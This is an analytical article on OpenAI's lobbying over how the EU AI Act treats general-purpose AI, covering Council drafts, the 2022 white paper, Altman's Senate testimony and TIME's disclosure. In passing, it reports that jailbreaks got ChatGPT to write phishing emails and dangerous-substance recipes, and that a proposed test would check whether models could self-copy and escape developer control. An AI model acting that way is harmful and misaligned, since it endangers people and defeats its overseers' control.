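# OpenAI's lobbying on general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

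## How the draft AI Act came to cover general-purpose AI, 2021 to 2022

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI argued in a seven-page paper sent to European Union officials that general-purpose systems such as its language model GPT-3 should not count as "high-risk" under the draft AI Act. TIME magazine made the paper public in June 2023 (Perrigo, 2023), a month after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged the US Congress to license the most powerful AI systems. Critics accused the company of asking for regulation in public while weakening it in private. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its comments and that it supported the law's aims.

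General-purpose AI can serve many different uses, rather than one use fixed by its maker. EU lawmakers had been arguing since 2021 about which company should be legally responsible when one builds a system with no particular use in mind and another puts it to a risky use.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, then each work out their own version, and all three settle the text in closed negotiations called trilogues. A different government holds the Council presidency every six months and writes the "compromise texts" that the other governments discuss. The Council's position on general-purpose AI reversed when the presidency changed hands. In Parliament, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache led the work and published their draft report on 20 April 2022, according to the Council of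 the EU's *Progress report* (2022).

### A law about uses

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) dealt with specific uses of AI and sorted them into four levels of risk. It would ban a few outright, such as social scoring by public authorities. It would leave minimal-risk uses alone; Euronews (2021) gave spam filters and video games as examples. Limited-risk systems would mainly have to be transparent. The National Law Review explained that a company running a chatbot, for example, would have to make users aware they were dealing with a machine.

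Most of the law concerned the remaining class, high-risk. Its Annex III listed uses that fell into this class, including uses in hiring and education. Companies could sell high-risk systems only on strict conditions, most of which bound the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU proposes new artificial intelligence regulation* (2021) listed the provider's duties: run a quality management system, write technical documentation, keep the system's logs, register the system, correct faults and cooperate with the authorities. The system had to be accurate and secure, and people had to be able to oversee it. Before any sale, the provider also needed a conformity assessment, a check that the system met all these requirements.

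The draft Act classified systems by their intended purpose. A program sold to rank job applicants was high-risk, while one that used much the same statistics to catch spam was not. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace this idea to EU product-safety law. It works well enough for most products, such as medical scanners, because the maker knows what they are for.

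GPT-3, released in June 2020, ten months before the Commission's proposal, had no specific purpose. Williams reported in *Inside Europe’s fight for ethical AI* (New Statesman, mid-2022) that Microsoft sold access to GPT-3 through its cloud service, and that customers could use it to build a chatbot, summarise reports or write marketing copy. A customer could also use it to assess job applications. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) explain in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the law has no basis for assigning a risk category to a system without a specific purpose.

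The Commission's proposal did not mention general-purpose AI systems. Companies further down the supply chain took on the provider's duties if they sold a high-risk system under their own name or changed its intended purpose. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had no duties for GPT-3 until someone put the model to a use listed as high-risk, and all the duties would then have fallen on whoever did so. Google welcomed the Commission's approach as "an appropriate balance", Williams reported, and Microsoft also supported it.

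### From exemption to partial duties

Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021, proposed writing this outcome into the law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November, added an Article 52a under which general-purpose systems had no intended purpose in the legal sense, and selling or using one would not by itself trigger any requirement. A company that used the system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the provider. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Williams that the text had "dumped all the effort and liability on small downstream deployers", most of which could neither inspect nor repair the model.

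France took over in January 2022 and turned the rule around. In the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, the French presidency deleted Article 52a and put three new articles, 4a to 4c, in its place. These covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Since no intended purpose existed from which to start, the drafters instructed readers to take every mention of intended purpose as a reference to possible high-risk use. The maker would then have to meet a selection of the high-risk requirements, whether or not its customers went on to train the model further on their own data:

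- risk management, data governance and technical documentation, with the documentation kept available to authorities for ten years;
- instructions for users, and standards of accuracy and cybersecurity;
- cooperation with companies that built high-risk products on the system, including the information they needed to comply, with protection for trade secrets.

The presidency softened these duties by letting makers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside inspector. Small and medium-sized firms would be exempt, as would any maker that in good faith ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions.

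The French text applied part of the high-risk regime to makers of general-purpose AI, with an exemption, but never declared the technology high-risk in itself. The "may be used" condition was very easy to meet for a model like GPT-3, which can draft almost any kind of text, so a maker that did not take the exemption would have fallen under the new articles more or less automatically.

To explain the Council's change of course, Williams described a "backlash" against the Slovenian text, while the presidency said in its progress report that it wanted a fair distribution of responsibilities and a level playing field along the supply chain. Both explanations could be true. Boine and Rolnick write instead that European policymakers noticed the gap after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and added rules late in the process. That may well describe the Parliament's work in 2023, but the Council had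 drafted an article on general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT's release and had proposed duties for the makers of such AI six months before it.

The reception in Parliament was lukewarm. Benifei told Williams that the French text improved on the Slovenian one but was "still not sufficient". He thought general-purpose systems should meet every requirement in the Act rather than only some of them, and he objected to the self-assessment and the exemption for smaller firms. Edwards also thought the text a big improvement, but she worried that the protection for trade secrets could make the duty to share information "pretty much" non-existent. She also noticed that the presidency had left out the requirement that humans be able to oversee the system. A model's maker would find that requirement extremely hard to meet, but its customers could do little about it on their own.

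### Who can see what

The large technology companies wanted the duties to stay with whoever chose the high-risk use. Google had proposed a separate legal category of "deployers", the businesses and organisations that put a general-purpose system into use. It was willing to give them information but wanted no further obligations. In April 2022 a Google vice-president, Marian Croak, argued at a Politico conference that general-purpose models should be exempt from the rules planned for high-risk systems, according to DataEthics' *Corporate Europe US Big Tech Lobbied Against Generative AI as High Risk*. Microsoft, which had by then invested more than $1 billion in OpenAI, argued in a joint industry letter that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI because makers could not "exhaustively guess and anticipate" what others would build, TIME reported in April 2023.

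The trade associations took the same position. On 27 September 2022 BSA (2022), a software lobby group that Microsoft had founded, led ten associations in asking the EU to reject the proposals. They argued that the change would overturn the Act's risk-based approach and put "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI". Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed another association, DigitalEurope, told Williams that most deployers would never use these systems for anything high-risk, and asked whether they should all have to meet the requirements anyway. She cited estimates that making a single AI product comply would cost €100,000 to €300,000. These figures come from an interested party, and they are modest for the makers of large models. Brookings' *The EU’s attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022) put the cost of developing one such model at perhaps many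 millions of dollars. For a small firm that builds on a model, the same compliance cost would be serious.

In October the U.S. government also objected to the new articles, which the Czech presidency had so far kept in its drafts after succeeding the French one in July. *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), an informal diplomatic document, argued that the articles imposed duties on makers without considering how much control each maker had over later use. It argued that makers might have "limited visibility" of where and how a customer ran the system, which they would need to know to manage risk under the Act. The U.S. government also wanted the information-sharing clause removed if it obliged makers to disclose trade secrets. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of its argument, because a downstream company that must carry the duties alone needs that information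 most.

The case for putting duties on makers also starts from the fact that knowledge is split along the supply chain, but it focuses on what the companies downstream don't know. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, set out this case in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, published in May 2022. It argued that one language system can underlie several hundred products, so a flaw in the system can reappear in all of them. Its example was GPT-3, in which researchers had found a bias against Muslims. If the maker left such a bias in place, it could affect news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, and the small companies selling these products would discover it only by experiment.

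Manufacturers already have to consider "reasonably foreseeable" use under product-safety law. The institute accepted that nobody can foresee every use, but thought a model's developers were best placed to try. It therefore wanted more than France had proposed. Developers would have to assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems in an EU database and submit to a conformity assessment by an outside body. The institute also argued that assessing a system once, at the developer, would spare hundreds of downstream companies much of the work.

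Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought that neither side could comply alone. Its late 2022 brief *Artificial Intelligence Act*, hosted by the think tank Open Future, illustrated this with a hypothetical case. Company A wants a language model to summarise writing samples from job applicants. It rents the model from company B over the internet and trains it further on samples from earlier applicants. The use is high-risk because the summaries feed into hiring.

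If A alone is the provider, it must document the model's design and training data, but it has seen neither, and B may regard both as trade secrets. If B alone is the provider, it does not know that its model is being used to read job applications, so it cannot test for accuracy in that setting or plan for human oversight. It also has no access to the samples that A used for the extra training. Mozilla concluded that B should meet every requirement it can, undergo the conformity assessment and give A the information it lacks, while A should test the system in realistic conditions and ensure that people supervise it.

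As the example shows, much of the quarrel came from treating the duties as one package. The industry was right that a maker cannot oversee a hiring process it does not know about, but that does not excuse the maker from documenting its own training data, which nobody else can do. Mozilla also warned that the Council's exemption would let makers avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions, which would return the burden to downstream companies.

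The French text expressly covered open-source models, which anyone may download and use freely. Brookings, a Washington research institute that counts Google among its donors, argued that this would expose volunteers and researchers to legal liability and leave the field to the largest companies. The exemption was of little help to them, since nobody can police misuse of a model after giving it away. Mozilla shared the concern and proposed excluding non-commercial open-source releases if the information that downstream companies needed was public. Neither argument gives much support for excluding GPT-3, which was a commercial product.

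### OpenAI's first meeting with the Commission

OpenAI entered this debate in June 2022, within weeks of the French proposal, when three of its employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. Perrigo obtained the Commission's record of the meeting through a freedom of information request. According to the record, OpenAI wanted the Commission to "clarify the risk framework" and wanted to know how it could help. Its staff worried that the law would class general-purpose systems as high-risk, and that more systems would end up in that class "by default".

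A Commission source with direct knowledge of the contacts gave Perrigo a fuller account on condition of anonymity. The officials had the impression that OpenAI, like the larger technology companies, feared "overregulation" that could hold back innovation. Its staff said they knew about the risks and were doing all they could to reduce them, but did not explicitly claim that these efforts had earned the company lighter rules. The source also said, "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like." The written record supports the account of OpenAI's worries, but this source is the only evidence for what the company left unsaid.

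## What OpenAI asked for in September 2022

Three months after the Brussels meeting, OpenAI set out its concerns in the *OpenAI White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, which, according to Perrigo, it sent to officials at the Commission and the Council. The paper predates ChatGPT and names three other systems: GPT-3, the image generator DALL·E, and Codex, which writes computer code.

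OpenAI applauded the EU for attempting comprehensive legislation, accepted that AI needed "oversight and governance" from outside the industry, and expected the Act to be "a key mechanism" for making AI tools safe. It then asked for four changes, concerning general-purpose systems, AI-generated content, safety updates, and the entries on hiring and education in Annex III.

### The exemption for general-purpose systems

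"By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it conceded that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. It feared that the Council's draft would capture all its general-purpose systems "by default". Those systems would then fall under the partial duties of Article 4b unless Article 4c exempted them.

Article 4c of the consolidated draft that the Council of the EU (2022) circulated on 15 June had three paragraphs. The first exempted a provider from the duties if it had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in its instructions. The second required the exclusion to be made in good faith and disallowed it if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". The third required a provider that detected or was told of "statistically significant trends of market misuse" to take all necessary measures against further misuse.

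OpenAI objected to the second paragraph. It was constantly studying how people might misuse its systems, and under this wording it could lose the exemption because of what it found. A company that never studied misuse would have no "sufficient reasons" and would keep the exemption, so the draft could encourage providers "to turn a blind eye to potential risks". OpenAI wanted to delete the paragraph and exempt any provider that excluded high-risk uses, carried out "periodic assessments to understand the possibility of misuse" and implemented "reasonable mitigation measures".

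The argument about incentives is persuasive. Almost any competent study of GPT-3 would conclude that people may misuse it, so the second paragraph took the exemption away from the companies that did such studies. The good-faith condition offered some protection against deliberate ignorance, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had chosen not to know something. The third paragraph, which OpenAI did not mention, weakens its case a little, because reports from outsiders would have obliged a provider to act even if it had never looked for misuse itself.

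The replacement is harder to defend. OpenAI did not define "reasonable", or say who should judge it or how much risk could remain. The Council's draft was much more specific about risk management, one of the duties in Article 4b. It required providers to identify known and foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as possible through design, test the system against measures fixed in advance, and bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. OpenAI's conditions amount to a looser version of this duty, and a provider that met them would have been exempt from all the others. It would not have had to show its assessments to anyone. Lawmakers could have removed the bad incentive without widening the exemption by requiring every provider, including exempt ones, to look for misuse.

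OpenAI also believed that it already qualified under the first paragraph, but its own account of its policies suggests that it may not have. The draft required a provider to exclude *any* high-risk use, and OpenAI kept that condition in its replacement. Yet it wrote elsewhere in the paper that it "generally disallows most" of the uses the Act deemed high-risk. For "high stakes applications" in law, medicine, politics, finance and civil services, it described extra scrutiny rather than a ban. OpenAI would probably have had to tighten its rules to be sure of the exemption.

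OpenAI could enforce such rules because customers used GPT-3 over the internet, through an application programming interface (API), while the model stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could review who signed up and stop repeated abuse, so the U.S. government's "limited visibility" argument applied less to it than to a developer who gives a model away. For the same reason, OpenAI's conditions would have suited companies that sell API access better than open-source projects.

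OpenAI's request was formally more modest than that of BSA and its allies, who asked the EU the same month to reject the new duties altogether, but the result would have been much the same for a company that qualified for the wider exemption. The draft law was also still changing. Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022) reports that on 23 September the presidency kept general-purpose systems in the law but stopped applying the requirements to them directly. Instead, after a detailed impact assessment, the Commission would specify how the requirements should apply.

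### Text that passes for human writing

OpenAI's next objection was to the draft report that Benifei and Tudorache had published in Parliament in April. The report contained no amendments on general-purpose AI, as Open Future notes, but it would have added two kinds of generated content to Annex III. OpenAI calls the new entry 1.8.a in its paper.

The first part of the entry in the European Parliament draft covered systems intended to turn "limited human input" into complex text that a reader would wrongly take for authentic human writing. The examples were news and opinion articles, novels, scripts and scientific articles. The second part covered audio or video that resembled real people and significantly distorted or fabricated what had happened.

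OpenAI argued that GPT-3 and DALL·E were "theoretically capable" of producing such content and that the entry could make both "inherently high-risk". It also pointed out that the entry overlapped with Article 52, the transparency article, which already dealt with disclosing AI-generated content. It proposed dropping the entry and relying on Article 52, amended if necessary. Providers could then, for instance, watermark their output or keep the ability to confirm whether their system had produced a given item. Under this change, GPT-3 would have faced disclosure duties instead of the full high-risk regime.

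When OpenAI quoted the entry, it left out the words about complex text and limited human input. Those words narrow the entry considerably, so a program that suggests the next few words to a writer would probably not have fallen under it. OpenAI also wrote about what its systems *could* generate, whereas the amendment applied to systems *intended* to generate such content. Its worry about GPT-3 was still reasonable, because the model could write a passable news article from a short prompt and it is hard to say what a general-purpose model is intended for. The worry about DALL·E had much less basis, because the amendment named only audio and video and DALL·E makes still pictures. Perrigo later described the amendment as covering "text or imagery", which follows OpenAI's reading rather than the amendment's wording.

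The overlap with Article 52 was deliberate. In their explanatory statement, Benifei and Tudorache wrote that both kinds of system should face high-risk requirements as well as transparency rules because of "their potential for deception". A recital, an introductory paragraph explaining the law, added that deepfakes can manipulate viewers and harm the people they depict, while machine-written articles can expose readers to "built-in biases or inaccuracies". A label helps with the deception, but it doesn't make an article accurate and does little for someone who appears in a fabricated video. The European Parliament draft also had a separate clause requiring users to disclose AI-written text, so the high-risk entry was clearly meant to do more than ensure disclosure.

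OpenAI did not press a better argument, which was that the entry treated all convincing machine-written text alike. A program for writing novels would have needed the same conformity assessment as one for rejecting job applicants. Requiring disclosure is more proportionate for novels, but the case for duties on data and accuracy is stronger for news and scientific articles, where errors matter more.

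The safeguards OpenAI listed were also weaker for GPT-3 than for DALL·E. OpenAI had developed ways to verify that an image came from DALL·E, and it prohibited images of specific individuals. It described no equivalent check for GPT-3 and relied on a rule that customers must not mislead people about AI-generated content. If a customer broke that rule and published the text elsewhere, readers would have had no way to tell that it came from GPT-3.

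### Safety updates

The draft required a new conformity assessment after every "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. It defined this as a change made after the system was on the market that affected its compliance with the high-risk requirements or altered its intended purpose. OpenAI feared that the definition would catch safety improvements. It gave the example of hate speech, which changes as new social movements appear, so a company may need to update its system quickly. If each update required a new assessment, users would have to wait for the safer version.

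OpenAI proposed exempting changes made for safety or to reduce risk, provided the company making them did not reasonably expect them to harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the company later had reason to believe that such harm had occurred or was likely, it would have to roll the change back and complete a new assessment before reintroducing it.

For hiring, education and most other uses in Annex III, the draft from the Council of the EU let providers assess themselves, as it did for general-purpose systems. The provider checked its technical documentation against the requirements and confirmed that its development process matched the documentation. Perrigo describes the procedure that OpenAI wanted to avoid as a "potentially lengthy assessment by E.U. officials", but in these cases a company would not have had to wait for officials before releasing a fix. Self-assessment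 would still have been a burden for a company that updates its models every few days.

The draft also contained an exception that OpenAI did not mention. Changes to a system that continued to learn after sale did not count as substantial if the provider had planned and documented them at the first assessment. This would have helped with foreseeable updates to some systems, but hardly with abuse that nobody had anticipated. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the rule might not affect it as a maker of general-purpose systems. It was concerned about high-risk applications that it or its customers might build.

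Under the proposed exemption, the company would have judged both its own motives and the likely effects of a change. A change made for safety can also do harm. For example, a stricter hate-speech filter might block people who are describing abuse they have suffered. Rolling back the filter would remove that harm but would also bring back the hate speech until the new assessment was complete. OpenAI's wording did not address this trade-off.

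The rollback rule also had the flaw OpenAI had criticised in Article 4c. It applied only once the provider had "reason to believe" that something was wrong, so a company that did not monitor the effects of its updates could leave them in place. Requiring providers to test each safety update and report it to the authorities afterwards would have allowed fast fixes while relying less on the company's word. The draft already required providers to describe relevant changes in their technical documentation, so the extra work would have been modest.

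### Job advertisements and test questions

The last request concerned the hiring and education entries in Annex III. Point 4(a), as OpenAI quoted it, covered systems for recruiting or selecting people. Its examples were "advertising vacancies", screening applications and evaluating candidates. OpenAI agreed that a system that makes employment decisions, or serves as "a primary input" to them, should be high-risk, but objected that the entry could also cover a writing aid.

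One OpenAI customer used GPT-3 to help people write and edit job descriptions. Under the draft wording, this tool served recruitment, for which "advertising vacancies" was the first example listed. The customer could therefore have become the provider of a high-risk system and had to meet the full set of duties before selling what was essentially a text editor. OpenAI might also have lost the exemption for GPT-3 on a strict reading of Article 4c, because it knowingly allowed this use and could hardly have claimed to exclude *any* high-risk use. The paper does not link the example to the exemption, but the link helps to explain why such a minor example mattered.

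OpenAI's replacement for point 4(a) covered systems "intended to make decisions regarding the suitability of natural persons for employment". Drafting an advertisement does not involve making decisions about applicants, so the customer's tool would not have been high-risk, and OpenAI could have allowed it without endangering its exemption. If the customer had used GPT-3 to filter applications, the system would have been high-risk under either wording. OpenAI wrote that it would not support using GPT-3 to determine who was eligible for a job.

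OpenAI was right about the advertisement itself. A person reviews the text before it goes out, and anyone can read the published version, whereas an applicant rarely sees the score that led to a rejection. Biased wording might put some people off applying, but an advertisement written by hand can do the same. The greater danger is in using AI to choose who sees the vacancy. OpenAI's text would arguably have kept that use in the high-risk class, since the text included systems "determining access to job vacancies".

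OpenAI made the same argument about exams. The education entry covered systems for "assessing students", and OpenAI feared this might include software that helps test writers draft questions. It proposed limiting the entry to systems that decide on admission or evaluate performance. A person would still choose and edit the questions, and the risk is low if that person checks them properly.

However, the replacement text went further than these examples required. OpenAI had accepted that a system used as a primary input to hiring decisions should be high-risk, but its wording mentioned only systems that "make decisions". The seller of a program that ranks applicants could have argued that the recruiter makes the decision, although the references to screening and evaluation would have weakened that argument.

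OpenAI's version also left out, without explanation, two other uses covered by the June draft from the Council of the EU: allocating tasks to workers on the basis of their behaviour or personal traits, and "steering the learning process" in education. Software that assigned shifts to delivery riders or decided what a pupil should study next might therefore no longer have counted as high-risk, though neither use involves drafting text for a human to edit. The education omission may have been accidental, because OpenAI quoted an earlier wording of that entry.

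At about the same time, national governments were considering a more general way to exclude minor uses. The Council of the EU's *MEMBER STATE comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA* reproduces a draft rule that would have made an Annex III system high-risk only if its output took effect without human validation, or if the output was more than "purely accessory" to a human decision and might therefore lead to a significant risk. This rule would probably have excluded the job-description tool too, because a person approves the text and a poor advertisement rarely threatens anyone's rights.

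OpenAI supported both adding uses to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, and removing them. It expected new high-risk uses to emerge as AI improved, and it backed other submissions that called for a fast way to add them. Faster additions could have worked against OpenAI, since each new entry might have covered something its customers were doing. OpenAI also welcomed a Czech proposal of July 2022 that would let the Commission delete entries through delegated acts, which change details of a law without reopening the whole text. The June draft had allowed only additions, and only within the eight areas already on the list. OpenAI wanted systems removed once they had "proven themselves sufficiently low risk" but did not suggest what should count as proof.

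## The 2023 disclosure and the dispute over consistency

OpenAI's staff met Commission officials on 31 March 2023, about two weeks after the company released GPT-4, its newest model. ChatGPT had already made OpenAI famous, and the staff demonstrated its safety features. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, which Perrigo later obtained, one employee explained that "learning by operating" was "of great importance". OpenAI used this phrase for releasing a model and then adjusting it in response to how the public used it. The company had wanted to protect this practice with its request on safety updates.

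OpenAI also told the officials that it could adjust ChatGPT's instructions so that it would refuse, for example, to explain how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo noted that this did not always work. Researchers had shown that carefully chosen prompts, or "jailbreaks", could get around the safety filters and make ChatGPT write phishing emails or give out recipes for dangerous substances.

### Altman's proposals in Washington

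On 16 May Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he called regulation of AI "essential" and asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Companies would have to test these models before release, internally and with outside help, and publish the results.

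Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing shows that Altman gave more detail when senators questioned him. Senator John Kennedy asked which two or three rules he would impose. Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

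Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold should lie. Altman thought a limit on the computing power used to build a model would be easiest to apply, but he preferred a list of capabilities. Pressed for examples, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents. He wanted a lighter framework for less capable models so the law would not hold back start-ups, researchers and open-source projects.

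Altman told Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. For existing AI he favoured disclosure, so that people would know when they are talking to a machine or looking at a generated image. OpenAI had taken a similar position in the white paper when it asked the EU to rely on the transparency article.

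Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict their release. Companies and open-source projects, they argued, should remain free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They wrote that the risks of existing systems "feel commensurate with other Internet technologies".

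This is consistent with what Altman told Hirono, but some of his other answers fit less well. When the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, asked about independent laboratories that would publish scorecards on models, Altman called it "a great idea" and said independent audits were "very important". He seemed to be talking about models already on the market, though he did not say that the audits should be compulsory. Manipulation is also a low threshold for licensing. Altman told Josh Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year, so GPT-4 might already have needed a licence. But he had offered manipulation as an example off the cuff, after asking to reply in writing instead.

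### The London remark

Altman spoke at University College London on 24 May, during a tour of European capitals. Afterwards he told reporters that OpenAI had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act as then worded. He said the company would try to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating". Perrigo (2023), reporting from the event, explained that Altman was mainly worried about the high-risk class, which might cover ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the remarks Perrigo reported, Altman spoke of "technical limits to what's possible" but did not name a requirement that OpenAI would be unable to meet. He also called the law "not inherently flawed".

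He was blunter with Reuters. He said the draft "would be overregulating" but added that "we have heard it's going to get pulled back", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, responded on 25 May by tweeting, "There is no point in attempting blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023). He told Reuters that the rules "cannot be bargained". He also promoted a voluntary pact to help companies prepare before the law took effect. The next day Altman tweeted that OpenAI was "excited to continue to operate here" and had no plans to leave, according to an Associated Press report carried by Courthouse News. By 30 May EU officials had announced that Breton would visit Altman in San Francisco in June to discuss how OpenAI would apply the rules (Inquirer, *EU's Breton to discuss AI rules with OpenAI CEO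 in June*, 2023).

"Blackmail" was a strong word for Altman's remark. Any company that cannot comply with a law has to leave the market or break the law, and he had said twice that OpenAI would try to comply. But he ran the company behind the industry's most talked-about product, and he spoke while lawmakers were still revising the text and he expected them to soften it. His remark put pressure on them whether or not he intended it to. He withdrew the prospect of leaving in his tweet, but not his objection to the high-risk class.

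### TIME's report and OpenAI's reply

On 20 June TIME published Perrigo's article together with the full white paper. Perrigo had used freedom of information requests to obtain documents from the Commission about its dealings with OpenAI, including records of their meetings in June 2022 and March 2023. He wrote that the company had lobbied for "significant elements" of the Act to be "watered down" to reduce its own burden, while Altman toured the world calling for regulation. He also reported that several of OpenAI's proposals had entered the "final text", meaning the version that Parliament approved on 14 June, which still had to go through the trilogue.

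Perrigo showed the white paper to two campaigners who followed the Act closely. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil-rights groups. She thought OpenAI, like many large technology companies, had used arguments about the public benefit of AI "to mask their financial interest in watering down the regulation". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital-rights organisation, summed up OpenAI's message as "trust us to self-regulate". He found it "very confusing" that the company asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety practices, but refused when anyone proposed making those practices a legal minimum.

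An OpenAI spokesperson replied that EU policymakers had asked for the company's input. In September 2022, the spokesperson said, OpenAI had therefore given them an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, and had commented on the then-current draft based on its experience. The spokesperson said that the Act had since "evolved substantially" and that OpenAI had spoken publicly about the technology's growing capabilities and use. The company was still talking to policymakers and supported the EU's goal of ensuring that AI tools are "built, deployed and used safely". The spokesperson also told Perrigo that OpenAI had supported Parliament's late decision to create a separate category for foundation models, Parliament's term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

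The claim that policymakers asked for the paper is plausible, although the documents Perrigo described do not include a request. OpenAI reportedly made no proposals at the June 2022 meeting, so officials may well have asked it afterward to put something in writing. But an invitation to comment does not explain why OpenAI asked for a wider exemption.

The spokesperson was also right that the Act had changed, but did not say whether OpenAI still stood by its requests. Less than four weeks earlier, Altman was still objecting to high-risk status for general-purpose systems.

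### Whether the positions conflict

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, defended OpenAI within days of the article. "Nor is it hypocrisy," he wrote in *AI #17* (2023), arguing that a company can oppose a bad regulation and still sincerely ask for good ones. He readily conceded that OpenAI had written the white paper to avoid a competitive disadvantage.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee had already explained how the two kinds of regulation differ in *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published in Understanding AI in the week of the Senate hearing. Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive, had recommended that the senators follow the EU in focusing on uses of AI, whereas Altman wanted to control the most powerful models themselves. Lee wrote that they differed because Altman worried that a sufficiently capable AI could threaten human survival, while the EU and IBM worried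 about harm to people in particular sectors. Someone with Altman's fear can consistently want a licence for a future model while opposing high-risk duties for GPT-3.

OpenAI's argument for exempting GPT-3 is harder to reconcile with Altman's testimony. The white paper attributed the risk to what customers did with a model, and that reasoning would also apply to a much more capable model. In Washington, Altman attributed the risk to the model's own capabilities, so a developer would need permission before releasing it to anyone. The two views are compatible if use matters most below some threshold and capability matters most above it, but the exemption OpenAI proposed to the EU had no such threshold. A sentence limiting it to models roughly as capable as GPT-3 would have removed most of the conflict.

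Altman's objection in London extended the argument from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This did not contradict his testimony, because he had told Hirono that existing models did not need licences. It does show that OpenAI kept arguing for a threshold for strict regulation above the models it was selling at the time. Supporting licences on those terms placed no immediate burden on the company, so his testimony is weak evidence of how much regulation it would accept for its own products.

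It is also unclear which version of the Act Altman had in mind. According to Lee, the EU had published a new draft earlier in May that would require makers of foundation models to tell regulators how they had trained a model, what it could do and how they were reducing its risks. OpenAI later said it supported this separate category. Altman may have been objecting to the Council's version, which still linked general-purpose AI to the high-risk requirements, or to details of the new draft. Either reading would make his position more coherent than it appeared in the headlines.

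Mowshowitz wrote that he knew of no evidence that OpenAI had lobbied to make anything in the Act stricter. That was slightly too harsh, since OpenAI had backed a faster way to add uses to the high-risk list. But it had not asked the EU for any of the main measures that Altman proposed to the Senate. The same newsletter quoted a researcher known as Davidad, who pointed out that the Act exempted research and development and did not provide for inspections when companies train the most advanced models. This supports OpenAI's case that the Act was not the kind of regulation it wanted, but it was also an obvious gap that OpenAI, as far as the published documents show, did not point out.

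### "Trust us to self-regulate"

Leufer's summary is mostly accurate, but OpenAI's proposal went beyond purely voluntary self-regulation. A provider that failed to meet the three conditions in the proposed text would have lost the exemption and faced the duties in the Council's draft.

But OpenAI had proposed no outside check on whether a provider met the conditions. The Council's draft also relied partly on trust, since it allowed self-assessment. Altman's proposals to the Senate went much further than either text. He wanted outside experts to verify that models met the safety standards, and an agency that could withdraw a model's licence.

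Leufer also complained that OpenAI would not accept its own practices as a "regulatory floor", and he was mostly right. A floor applies to everyone, and lawmakers can add duties on top of it. OpenAI offered some of its practices as a way to avoid the other duties, and it left some out of its proposed text. In the white paper, OpenAI wrote that it monitored and audited the applications its customers built, and that it released products with strict limits which it loosened gradually. A regulator might have counted these as "reasonable mitigation measures", but the proposed wording required neither. OpenAI came closer to accepting a floor for AI-generated content, where it was willing to let the law require safeguards such as watermarks.

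### What OpenAI kept private

Altman was open about his general view of the Act. Courthouse News reported that he told his London audience "you really don't want to overregulate this" before you know what shape the technology will take. Perrigo had noted in May that OpenAI did not regard its general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. But the public did not know which clauses the company wanted to delete or what it wanted in their place.

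In his written testimony, Altman told the Senate that OpenAI was "actively engaging with policymakers around the world" to discuss regulation. He did not mention the AI Act or the changes that OpenAI had requested. His testimony was incomplete, though not false. The senators were considering American law, but they might have wanted to know how the company had responded to the most advanced attempt at regulation elsewhere.

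Companies often send officials comments without publishing them, and OpenAI did not have to announce its own. Had the paper been public, though, outside experts could have pointed out, while officials were still considering it, that it quoted Parliament's amendment incompletely and left uses out of its hiring entry. Few of those experts had the same access to officials as OpenAI. In 2023, 86 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with industry, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023).

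The officials may not have had all the relevant information either. Altman testified that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it in March 2023. The model therefore probably existed when OpenAI sent the white paper, which discussed GPT-3 but did not mention a successor. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for not revealing unreleased products, but the exemption would have covered GPT-4 too, and officials who judged the request by GPT-3's capabilities would have underestimated its effect.

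### Self-interest

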